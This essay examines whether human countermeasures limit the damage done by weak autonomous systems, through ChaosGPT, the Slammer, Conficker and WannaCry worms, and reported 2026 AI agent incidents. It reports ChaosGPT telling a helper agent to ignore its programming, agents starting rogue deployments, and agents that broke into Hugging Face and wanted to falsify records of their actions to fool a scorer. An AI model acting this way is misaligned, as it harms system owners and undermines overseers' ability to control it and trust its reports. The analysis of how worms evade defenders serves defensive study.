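# Whether human countermeasures limit the damage that unintelligent autonomous systems can do

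## The argument that people stop weak systems before they do great harm

An autonomous system is a machine or program that keeps acting without a person approving each step. Simple examples are computer worms, which copy themselves from one machine to the next, and programs that buy and sell shares. AI agents, a newer kind, are language models that can use tools such as a web browser and work towards a goal someone has set. When an autonomous system does harm, people try to stop it by repairing the flaw it exploits, cutting its connections, closing its accounts or switching it off. These actions are called countermeasures, and the defenders are the people and organisations who take them, along with the tools they use.

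People who discuss the dangers of AI often argue that a weak system can do only local harm, because somebody will notice it and stop it. Some writers who are very worried about stronger systems accept this for present ones. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, says that agents already go rogue now and then, but that they are not smart enough, or physically capable enough, to keep people from unplugging the computer. The argument that people will stop weak systems is plausible and often right. But a harmful system may have done little damage either because people stopped it or because it was never going to get far, and only the first case is evidence for the argument.

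### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Auto-GPT was a new open-source program that turned a language model into an agent by having it break a goal into smaller tasks, carry them out with web searches, saved files and helper agents, and write down its reasons at each step. The user named this instance ChaosGPT, set it to run continuously until it had reached its goals, and posted a video of the result.

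Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article on the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It started a second agent, running on the older model GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. That agent replied that it was focused only on peace, so ChaosGPT drew up a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the program decided to gain power by manipulating people, and to do so legally.

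When Vice wrote about the program, its only effects on the world had been two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers. *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*, also from Vice, covers a second video from some days later, in which the program ranked its goals by how achievable they were. It put control through manipulation first and proposed to start by reading the comments on its own tweets.

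(Accounts differ on which model did the work. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, present ChaosGPT as a use of GPT-4 a month after that model's release, and IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* quotes Auto-GPT's makers to the effect that GPT-4 drove the program. The Decoder has it running on GPT-3.5. The helper agent may be the source of the confusion.)

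The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* says that little came of ChaosGPT because it lacked both intelligence and means, and that the worst it could do was tweet. Hendrycks and colleagues, who work at the same centre, say it could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

ChaosGPT reached its model through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have cut off its access. Twitter could have closed its account, and the user could have ended the program at any moment. But the harm would have stayed negligible even if none of them had acted. ChaosGPT is therefore good evidence that a sufficiently weak agent does no damage, but it tells us almost nothing about how well people can stop an agent that is able to cause harm.

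### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The harm that a weak system does builds up gradually.
2. People notice it while the harm is still small.
3. They have the means to stop the system.
4. The system does not change its behaviour to defeat those means.

Therefore the damage stays bounded.

The premises imply only that the damage stops at about the level it has reached when the countermeasures take effect, which is a weaker conclusion than "bounded" suggests. That level depends on how fast the harm grows and how long people take to respond, so "bounded" damage could mean two tweets or harm to a country's hospitals.

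Harm can be gradual within a single incident or across generations of systems. Within an incident, the damage rises over hours or weeks, so someone could step in while it is still small. A program that wipes a database with one command gives no such chance. Across generations, slightly stronger systems do slightly more harm, so the failures of today's agents give fair warning of later ones. The argument needs harm to be gradual within incidents. People who take comfort from ChaosGPT usually also assume that it is gradual across generations, which is open to a serious objection. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as a primate a tenth of the way to being a hominid does not travel a tenth of the distance to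 the moon. On this view weak systems are "passively safe", meaning that they are harmless because of what they cannot do, whatever anyone does about them, and a long run of harmless failures could end suddenly. This seems right about what one may infer from ChaosGPT, but it leaves open whether people could stop a somewhat stronger system once it had begun to do visible damage.

Detection time is the delay between the first harmful act and someone recognising it as harmful. Some harm is obvious immediately, as when screens go blank, but data theft is harder to notice, and so is a program that sits on a machine waiting for instructions.

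Stopping a system takes both tools and people who are ready to use them. *Will there be warning shots?* is pessimistic about people's readiness. It argues that when a model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong, and the public is unconcerned. It also points out that research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted after the COVID pandemic, as of August 2025, although nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident as the cause. Both examples concern how people learn from an incident after it is over. During an incident, when the damage is visible and growing, defenders have much stronger reasons to act, so the examples count less against this argument than against a general faith that people will heed warnings.

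The premise that the system does not change its behaviour does not always hold. A clever system could work out what the defenders will do next, but a stupid system can also change if the people who run it modify it each time the defenders find an answer. Some change happens without anyone planning it. If defenders remove the copies that are easiest to find, the remaining copies will be the ones that are harder to find.

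*Polluting the Agentic Commons* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) uses a story to show how several of the argument's premises might fail together. A rejected lover gives a malicious bot a profile of his former partner and instructs it to terrorise her, avoid detection and copy itself. The bot floods her phone with threats, sends her food that she is allergic to and applies for credit cards in her name. When she moves house, it works out her new address from a photograph. The man comes to regret what he has done but cannot stop the bot, because it is now running unnoticed on thousands of computers, and the copies coordinate through cryptic posts on an anonymous account. *Polluting the Agentic Commons* says that none of this requires superintelligence and that the capabilities "mostly already exist". That overstated what bots could do in April 2023, since only a week earlier ChaosGPT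 had failed to persuade a second chatbot to help it. Still, the story identifies a real condition for this kind of harm, which is that models are small enough to run unnoticed on an ordinary computer. A bot using such a model does not depend on any company that could cut it off.

The worms, the faulty software update, the trading programs, the false nuclear alarm and the AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 each tested at least one of the four premises.

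### What it takes to stop a system

Countermeasures differ a good deal in what they demand of the defenders.

A patch is a change to software that closes the flaw a system uses to get in. Someone has to identify the flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and every owner of an affected machine has to install it, which is often the slow part. A patch protects machines the system has not yet reached, but it may not remove the system from machines it has already entered.

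Blocking means refusing to carry the system's traffic or grant its requests, as when a network operator drops messages of a certain form or a company cancels a stolen password. Defenders need a feature that distinguishes harmful traffic from ordinary traffic, and control of a point the harmful traffic must pass through. If the feature is too broad, the block also affects people who have done nothing wrong. An old worm that sends the same few hundred bytes to every address is easy to distinguish, but an agent that browses the web and writes ordinary English is much harder.

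Defenders can take a system down by removing a resource it cannot run without, known as a chokepoint. This might be a domain name from which all the copies fetch their instructions, a credential, or access to a model on somebody's servers. This countermeasure takes the least effort, since one action may disable every copy at once. But a chokepoint has to exist, the defenders have to know about it, and whoever controls it has to cooperate or be someone a court can compel. OpenAI's servers were a chokepoint for ChaosGPT. The bot in the Foundation for American Innovation's story has none, except arguably the anonymous account, and its copies would keep running without that account.

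Finally, defenders can shut a system down by switching off the program or the machines it runs on. This works on any system, provided that they know where it is running, have authority over those machines and can accept losing whatever else the machines were doing. These conditions are hard to meet at scale. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts an exercise in Washington, D.C., based on the scenario AI 2027, in which the participants faced an openly rogue AI and had the world's AI servers unplugged. This took a few months in the game. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the participants judged that they had lost. They had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them against it. The result reflects what the players found believable, and the AI was far from weak. But the delay came from the people, so a stupid system on as many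 machines would have had the same extra time.

### Growth and delay

For a system that copies itself, simple arithmetic connects the response to the damage. If nobody opposes it and each copy makes further copies at a steady pace, the number of copies at time t is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the number at the start and d is the doubling time. Let there be one copy at the start and a doubling every hour. Defenders who respond after 10 hours then meet 2¹⁰ copies, which is 1,024. Defenders who respond after 20 hours meet 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. They took twice as long and have a problem a thousand times as large.

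The response time here runs from the first harmful act until the countermeasures take effect, so it includes the detection time and everything after it: the meetings, the testing of a patch, the telephone calls to a registrar in another time zone. Whether 20 hours is fast or slow depends entirely on d. Against a system that doubles once a week, defenders who need 20 hours meet only about 9 per cent more copies than there were at the start. So it makes little sense to ask whether people respond quickly, full stop. (The formula also treats d as fixed. If copies help one another to spread, growth can speed up as the population gets larger.)

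Human countermeasures shrink a self-copying system only if they remove copies faster than the system makes them. If the copies double every hour and defenders remove a share r of them at the end of each hour, the population is multiplied by 2(1 − r) each hour, so it shrinks only if r is more than one half. Removing 40 per cent of all copies every hour would be a remarkable effort, but the population would still grow by 20 per cent an hour. If defenders remove 60 per cent, it shrinks by a fifth each hour, and a million copies take about 62 hours to disappear. At 75 per cent, they take about 20 hours. In general, if the population doubles every d hours, the hourly removal rate has to exceed 1 − 2^(−1/d). For a system that doubles once a day, that is only about 2.8 per cent, which patient people can manage by hand.

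Different countermeasures limit a system in different ways. Cleaning machines one at a time raises the rate at which copies are removed. Patching and blocking slow the system's growth, so a modest removal rate is enough to contain it. If owners clean machines without patching them, the system may come back. Shutting down a chokepoint that the system depends on can disable nearly every copy at once, however many there are. Acting late therefore matters less to the clean-up with this response than with the others, though it can't undo the harm already done.

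Early detection did not stop the omicron variant of COVID-19 from spreading widely. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. The virus could not plan, and people knew what it was and had countermeasures, but it spread faster than they could contain it. The comparison with software is loose, because people can reinstall an infected computer or send out a patch overnight, and medicine has no equivalent. But the case does show that a mindless replicator can overwhelm alert defenders through rapid growth alone.

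### Limits that are not countermeasures

No population doubles for ever. If a worm doubled every ten minutes, the formula would give about 10¹⁸ copies after ten hours, far more than there are computers. Long before that the system runs out of targets. A standard way to allow for this is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as more of the copying attempts land on machines that already have a copy. With K machines that the system is able to infect,

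N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d)).

If K is 100,000, with the same doubling time of one hour and a single copy at the start, there are about 1,014 copies after 10 hours, hardly different from before, and about 91,000 after 20 hours. Defenders who act at that point are protecting only the last 9 per cent of the machines. They do very little to contain the outbreak, which stops mostly because the system has few machines left to spread to. But anyone who later reads that it stopped at around 91,000 could easily give the defenders the credit.

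The other limit is the harm that the system does to each target. Total damage is roughly the number of targets multiplied by the damage to each. A worm that only copies itself can infect a million machines and cause little more than slow connections and tedious cleanup. If its author added an instruction to erase the disk, the worm would do far more damage without being any smarter or spreading any faster. A single program that controls a power station or a large trading account might do more damage than the worm does on a million machines.

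Both limits reduce damage whether or not anyone responds, but neither offers much assurance about the next system, which may find more targets or harm them more severely. Judging how much the human response helped in a given case requires estimating how much damage the system would have done without it.

### The meaning of "unintelligent"

A worm is plainly unintelligent, but calling an AI agent of 2026 unintelligent needs some explanation, since agents had become very good at hacking by then. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break through. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges.

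Skill at a task, however, differs from the ability to anticipate defenders, which means predicting what they will notice and do, and choosing actions accordingly. "Unintelligent" here means lacking that ability, which draws on several others, such as knowing who is watching and planning over long periods. A system can be excellent at breaking into networks and still be unintelligent in this sense, like a burglar who can open any lock but never considers whether the house has an alarm.

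Tests tend to measure a model's skill at attacking but not its ability to anticipate how defenders will respond. AISI notes that its cyber ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. A model could therefore complete such a range without trying to avoid detection, and AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

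Limited evidence from early 2026 suggests that AI agents are better at starting a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, than at keeping one going. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, attributes this weakness to the agents' poor strategic judgment and reliability, and says they could not have kept such a deployment going against a serious investigation.

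The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly fits the same description. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into the company's servers, which took real skill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents wanted to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about this was always about tricking the automated program that would score their test, never about tricking people. The agents also did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning, where anyone who looked could read their intentions.

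The agents did, however, predict what the scorer would check and act accordingly, although their prediction was wrong. A system would need the same kind of thinking against human defenders, but here the agents applied it to software. So the ability to anticipate an opponent comes in degrees, and an agent may have some of it against one opponent and almost none against another. METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust as capabilities advanced.

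## The Slammer worm of 2003, which spread faster than people could react

Slammer was a computer worm that began to spread across the internet shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It consisted of 376 bytes of code, never changed its behaviour, and could not detect attempts to stop it. Network operators had an easy way to block it. So two of the argument's premises hold: the defenders had the means to stop the system, and the system did nothing to defeat those means. The worm's advantage was that it spread faster than people could react.

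### How a worm that guesses addresses spreads

In 2003 an internet address was one of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible numbers. A worm that scans at random picks one of these numbers, sends an attack to that address, then picks another. Most attempts fail because no machine uses the address or the machine there does not run the vulnerable software. Occasionally an attempt reaches a vulnerable machine, which then starts sending attacks too.

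Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a paper on how to contain worms, describe this process with an equation from the study of infectious disease. Let K be the number of vulnerable machines, r the number of addresses that each infected machine tries per second, and i the share of the vulnerable machines that already have the worm. Each attempt has a chance of K/2³² of reaching a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine reaches β = rK/2³² of them per second. Only the share 1 − i does not yet have the worm, which gives

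di/dt = β · i · (1 − i).

While i is tiny, the last factor is close to 1 and the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/β seconds. As i rises, that factor shrinks, producing the logistic curve described earlier.

### The first ten minutes

Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and in a desktop version of it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the worm's spread by monitoring ranges of addresses scattered around the internet, some of them unused. Hardly anyone has a reason to contact an unused address, so nearly all the traffic to one comes from scanning, and the researchers could use this sample to estimate the total amount of scanning. They found that Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

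Researchers counted 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because faults in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (plus or minus one second), according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, an earlier report by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Sapphire was another name for the worm. Code Red, a worm that infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001, had taken 37 minutes to double. After about three minutes, copies of Slammer were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second.

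The equation comes close to the measured figure. Early on, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, each infected machine would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds. The two figures would agree if there were somewhat more vulnerable machines than the researchers could count.

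Slammer reached this speed with a simple design. It fitted into a single message that needed no answer, so an infected server could send out copies as fast as its internet connection would carry them. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could send itself. Slammer's author even made mistakes in the random-number generator, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, but the copies started from different points and together covered all of it.

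Traffic from infected machines filled their own sites' connections and crashed network equipment, although the worm carried no instruction to damage anything. In *Internet Attack's Disruptions More Serious Than Many Thought Possible*, Bridis (2003) reported for the Associated Press that emergency dispatchers outside Seattle, who served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, worked with pencil and paper for hours. Many customers of Bank of America and of some large Canadian banks could not withdraw cash. In *Information Security*, his testimony to Congress for the General Accounting Office, Dacey (2003) also reported that flights were cancelled and that the worm stopped computers from communicating at a nuclear power plant and disrupted two important systems there.

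Even experts had not expected Slammer to affect cash machines. Howard Schmidt, a White House adviser on computer security, told Bridis that early reports suggested the banks' private networks overlapped with parts of the public internet. eWeek, a trade magazine, reported that Slammer got into the machines that controlled Bank of America's cash-machine network.

### What the defenders did, and when

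Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared, but many owners had not installed it. Slammer even infected some of Microsoft's own systems, according to media reports that Dacey cites. Carelessness may not fully explain this, because Arbor Networks, a network-security firm, recalls that Microsoft issued further patches and then withdrew them when it had trouble making one that worked on every affected system.

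On the night of the outbreak, network operators shared reports on mailing lists. Donelan (2003), in *The minutes seem like hours*, went back through the list that North American operators used and found the first complaint of trouble 13 minutes after the worm appeared. The first message to mention port 1434, which Slammer always used, came about an hour after the start. (A port is a number on each message that tells the receiving machine which program the message is for.) At 07:11 UTC Bacarella (2003), in *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*, asked everyone who ran a router to block the port, but added that he could not guarantee he was right. An hour later Leber (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, wrote that his company, the internet provider Hurricane Electric, had needed to block the port temporarily. The official warning, CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server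 Worm* (2003), went out at 17:01 UTC, more than eleven hours after the worm appeared.

Some defenders reacted faster than these public messages suggest. Moore and colleagues found that many sites were filtering the port within an hour, and according to APNIC's retrospective *Slammer* (2023), private groups of security specialists identified the traffic almost at once and recommended the same filter. This was a very good response for a Friday night in America, but it was far too slow to protect the vulnerable machines. If the worm started from one machine and doubled every 8.5 seconds, it had infected a tenth of its targets after about 110 seconds. It had infected nearly all of them by the time of the first complaint on the operators' list, so the filters, as Moore and colleagues conclude, "did nothing to limit the worm's spread".

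The filters shortened the disruption. Slammer had no instruction to stop, so its copies would have kept flooding the network until their machines stopped or someone intervened. APNIC describes many hours of instability, which lasted until operators installed filters more widely. Bridis reports that congestion was almost back to normal by Monday.

The clean-up was also fast by the standards of the time. Moore and colleagues note that after Code Red, it took sixteen days for most owners to fix the flaw. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that owners had done most of the patching for Slammer by Monday, although Microsoft was still counting 6,800 downloads of the patch an hour that day. But an employee of J.P. Morgan Chase told eWeek that frightened colleagues had made things worse by putting the patch for SQL Server 2000 on machines running an older version.

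The first premise of the argument is that harm builds up gradually. Slammer's did, in the sense that the number of infected machines rose along a smooth curve through about sixteen doublings. But those doublings took a few minutes, and the outbreak was over before the people who had to respond heard of it. Gradual growth helps defenders only if it is slow compared with their response time, so the premise needs to include that condition. The second premise, that people notice while the harm is still small, failed for the same reason.

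### What kept the damage down

The worm's lack of a destructive payload probably mattered most. In a release from SDSC, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed Slammer, said that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected. Nothing that the defenders did that night would have prevented this, since the worm already had code running on almost every vulnerable machine. A few more lines from the author would have turned a weekend of disruption into the loss of data on some 75,000 servers. (NotPetya, the subject of a later section, did carry a destructive payload.)

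Slammer also had few targets. It could infect only machines running an unpatched copy of one database program, and it probably reached fewer machines than Code Red, which spread far more slowly. If the flaw had been in more popular software, Slammer would have had more machines to infect and, according to the equation, would have spread faster.

The narrow target also helped the defenders. Ordinary internet traffic made little use of port 1434, so they could block it with almost no disruption. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had attacked through the port for web pages, or the one for looking up domain names, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

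Congestion did little to limit the damage. So many copies of the worm were competing for the same connections that they slowed one another down. At its early pace, the worm would have reached 90 per cent of its targets in under three minutes, so congestion may have delayed it by several minutes. But it still infected nearly all of them, and the congestion was itself most of the harm. The congestion also alerted people to the worm. Moore and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped scanning once it had infected everything, then stayed on more than 75,000 machines for later use. They estimate that defenders would have needed hours or days to identify such an attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

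One human countermeasure, the patch of July 2002, did limit the spread. It is unclear how many owners had installed it, so nobody can say how much larger the outbreak would otherwise have been, but those owners are the only defenders who can claim to have kept any machines from being infected. They had months to install the patch, and they did so before the worm appeared.

### How fast a defence would have to be

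*Internet Quarantine* estimates how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm, and how much of the internet their defences would have to cover. Moore and colleagues based their simulated worm on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying 10 random addresses a second in the basic version. Chance affects such outbreaks considerably, because a worm that happens to find vulnerable machines early keeps its advantage. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, but in 5 runs out of 100 it had infected more than about 80 per cent. The researchers therefore ran each case at least 100 times and judged a defence by the level that infections stayed below after 24 hours in 95 per cent of runs. They called a defence completely effective if that level was no more than 1 per cent.

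A simulation compared two methods of defense. In address blacklisting, defenders share a list of infected machines and refuse all traffic from them. In content filtering, they share a pattern that identifies the worm's messages and refuse any message that matches it. The first runs favored the defenders, since every machine on the internet took part and received each warning at the same moment.

Blacklisting worked if defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. This threshold follows from the equation, because with these numbers an infected machine takes about 20 minutes, on average, to find a victim. If defenders block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering worked with a reaction time of up to two hours. The worm spreads freely until the filter is in place, but the filter then blocks every copy at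 once, including copies from machines that nobody has identified as infected. Defenders therefore have to react in time only once, whereas blacklisting requires them to do so for every newly infected machine.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. For a worm making 100 attempts a second, holding infections to 10 per cent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

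Slammer was close to the fastest of these. In the equation, a worm's speed depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines. Slammer's 4,000 attempts a second against 75,000 machines are therefore equivalent to about 830 a second against the simulated 360,000. Defenders would have needed to have a content filter in place everywhere within a little over two minutes. If they had used blacklisting instead, they would have had about 14 seconds to block each infected machine.

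Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They mapped about 339,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected onto the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001, and gave the defenders content filters with a two-hour reaction time.

| Who filters | Share infected after 24 hours (Code Red's speed) |
|---|---|
| Customers' networks in 75% of the 11,582 networks | over 25% |
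| The 20 largest internet providers | a minority |
| The 40 largest internet providers | under 5% |

Filtering at a few large providers worked better than filtering at thousands of customers because the providers carry other people's traffic. The ten largest were on almost 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. Filters at the 100 largest covered about 99 per cent of the paths, but a worm making 100 attempts a second could still spread through the rest. Even if the filters reacted in less than a second, they could not hold infections below 18 per cent. Slammer was in effect eight times as fast as that worm.

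The researchers concluded from both the simulations and the measurements of Slammer that defences against such worms have to be automatic. This seems right, since a person can hardly read an alert in two minutes, let alone persuade dozens of companies to change their routers. But in the simulations, an automatic response can also fail if it covers too little of the network. It also has to distinguish the worm from legitimate traffic without a person to check, which would have been easy with Slammer but much harder with a worm that used the same port as the web.

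Some automatic countermeasures are always on, so they don't have to detect a worm first. *Internet Quarantine* mentions a proposal to have every computer limit how quickly it contacts machines it has not contacted before. If everyone adopted it, this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten while barely affecting most ordinary use, though the worm would still spread exponentially. Stock exchanges, which face programs that trade faster than people can follow, also rely on brakes set up in advance.

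## The Conficker worm of 2008, whose authors answered each countermeasure

Unlike Slammer, which never changed after its release, Conficker went through five versions in under five months. It was a worm that began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008. Its authors were building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that they could control remotely, and they wrote several of the versions in response to something defenders had just done.

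As with Slammer, the patch came before the worm. Microsoft released it on 23 October 2008, without waiting for its monthly update, because it saw that a worm could use the flaw. Conficker appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

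Conficker spread far more slowly than Slammer. On the evening of 20 November, sensors at the research institute SRI International detected about 3,000 infected computers an hour, most of them carrying older worms. By nine the next morning they were detecting 115,000 an hour. The rate had doubled at least every three hours or so, compared with every 8.5 seconds for Slammer. This was still too fast for anyone to contain the worm that night, but it left people time to organise against whatever its authors planned next.

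### 250 names a day

Earlier botnets received commands through a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker's authors planned for this by having each infected machine calculate a new list of 250 random-looking domain names every day and try them all for new code. The authors could run the same calculation, register one of the names in advance and wait for the machines to connect. To cut the machines off, defenders had to control all 250 names every day. The authors also signed their updates cryptographically, so a rival who registered a name could not use it to take over the network.

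Version A downloaded a file from a public website to work out where an internet address was located. Researchers first responded by shutting off access to the file, which may have slowed the worm a little. Version B, released on 29 December, included the file. It could also spread through USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords, so installing the patch no longer fully protected an office network, and it disabled many antivirus programs.

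Researchers easily worked out how the worm calculated its lists. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that by January a security company called Support Intelligence was registering about 500 of the names a day at its own expense. Piscitello worked on security at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Another company, FireEye, had already tried the same approach in November 2008, registering the names that a botnet called Srizbi was looking for. After about two weeks FireEye could not afford to continue, and Srizbi's authors took their network back.

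On 28 January 2009 Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help, and on 3 February the main parties met in Atlanta. ICANN agreed to waive its fees. The companies that run .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz began blocking Conficker's domain names, and the Chinese registry, whose cooperation the group had worried about, soon did the same for .cn. When the coalition, later known as the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name on Conficker's lists for the next ten days.

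### 50,000 names a day

The authors replied within four days. A version that appeared on 16 February could accept updates without contacting a domain name at all. Version C, which researchers identified later that month, went much further. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 names a day, spread over about 110 top-level domains (the endings of domain names), most of them belonging to individual countries. Infected machines could also find one another and pass updates along directly. (Researchers labelled the versions differently. These are SRI's labels, and Microsoft's version D is SRI's C.)

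The longer list made each name less useful, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. One name could therefore reach about 1 per cent of the machines in a day, whereas one name from version B's list could reach all of them. But if defenders failed to block one name in a thousand, they would leave 50 of the 50,000 names free every day, compared with one every four days when there were 250 names a day. An author who registered all 50 could reach 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, of the machines in a day. Reaching far fewer machines might have been enough, since those that got an update could pass it to others. Some members of the group suspected that the list was mainly a decoy to use up their time, and that the direct links between machines were the real threat.

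Blocking domain names "does not scale", as Piscitello puts it, but the defenders tried, with less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 registries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them, and its contact details for some were out of date. Some registries would not block a name without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The defenders' mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's authors were reading it.

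The defenders also had to protect the owners of legitimate websites, because the worm's random domain names sometimes matched real ones. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of infected machines might have crashed its website. The airline redirected the address to the defenders' servers in time.

The defenders also made mistakes. On 10 and 17 March they failed to register domain names they should have held, and the worm's authors used the gaps to move machines to version C. In all, nearly a million machines moved to that version. One defender wrote to the rest of the group that they had lost that battle.

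But the authors had also made a mistake by writing the date of 1 April into version C, where researchers could read it. This gave the defenders a deadline. According to the Rendon Group, the defenders had blocked all the names by that day, and nothing happened. About a week later the authors used the direct links instead to send version C machines another update, version E, which installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product that frightened people into paying for it. Version E deleted itself on 3 May, leaving version C behind. The authors had released nothing more by the time the Rendon Group wrote its history.

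### Where the foresight came from

A copy of version B could not detect that defenders had registered its domain names. It tried all 250, got no valid update, and tried again later, indefinitely. The worm's authors did everything that looks like cunning. Before the release, for example, they chose a changing list of names over a fixed one. Afterward, they watched the defenders and rewrote the worm. They evidently followed security research closely, since version B used a cryptographic method published less than three months earlier.

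The argument's fourth premise, that the system does not adapt, was therefore true of each copy of Conficker but false of Conficker as a whole. The people who maintain an unintelligent program can anticipate defenders and change the program accordingly. One small company could pay to register version A's names itself, but after a few weeks of programming by the worm's authors, the same job required negotiating with more than 100 registries around the world.

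Borrowed foresight has two drawbacks for the borrower. One is speed. The authors needed days or weeks for each reply, much as the defenders did, which is why the defenders could keep up at all. Several of them told the Rendon Group that if analysing the worm had taken six months, it would have been far too late. The other drawback is that new instructions have to reach the copies. The authors' improvements travelled largely through the domain names that the defenders were blocking, so most of the network never received version C and went on following the rules of December 2008. A program that could revise itself would not need that connection. (A later section covers experiments on whether AI agents can do so.)

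### WannaCry, which one domain name stopped

WannaCry's developers anticipated their opponents much less well than Conficker's had. The worm appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom for them. As with Conficker, Microsoft had already released a patch, this time in March.

That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm was contacting a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. He registered it for about ten dollars, as he often did with such names, to count the infected machines. He did not know that each new copy of the worm tried to contact this domain before doing anything else, and quit if it got an answer. His registration stopped the outbreak almost everywhere within hours of its start.

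The authors most likely added the check to hide the worm from researchers. Laboratories often study malicious software on an isolated machine that answers every request, including requests for names that do not exist, so an answer from a nonexistent name would suggest that the worm was in a laboratory. If so, the authors foresaw that people would study their program but overlooked the possibility that somebody would buy the name. Checking a different random name each time would have served the same purpose without giving Hutchins a fixed name to register.

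His discovery came too late for many people. Two days after the outbreak began, Europol put the number of victims at more than 200,000 in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had been turning patients away. Registering the name did not decrypt anybody's files or protect machines that could not reach the name because their networks lacked a direct connection to the internet.

New variants appeared within days. Some looked for a different domain name, which researchers registered in turn. Others skipped the check, but the most common of these carried a damaged copy of the encrypting program, so they spread without locking any files. The variants appear to have been made by people who edited the finished worm without having its source code. Meanwhile, owners were installing the patch, which Microsoft had issued even for Windows XP, a system it no longer supported. But machines that nobody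 updated remained vulnerable, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

Hutchins's countermeasure limited the damage from WannaCry, since the worm was still spreading when he acted and would have infected many more machines. But it depended on a mistake that WannaCry's authors could have avoided with a line or two of code, and that Conficker's authors had not made eight years earlier.

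### Whether the defenders kept Conficker's authors out

It is harder to say how much the countermeasures against Conficker achieved. The worm gave its authors a network of millions of computers, which some experts thought could disrupt whole countries or the internet itself. The network's only known use was to install other criminals' software for a few weeks in 2009.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program, at $50 to $100 each, and that in 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the ring behind it, which had taken $72 million. Conficker can hardly have supplied all these customers, because only about a million machines had version C and nearly every owner would have had to buy the program. The scheme did harm, but it was ordinary fraud and far less serious than the attack people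 had feared.

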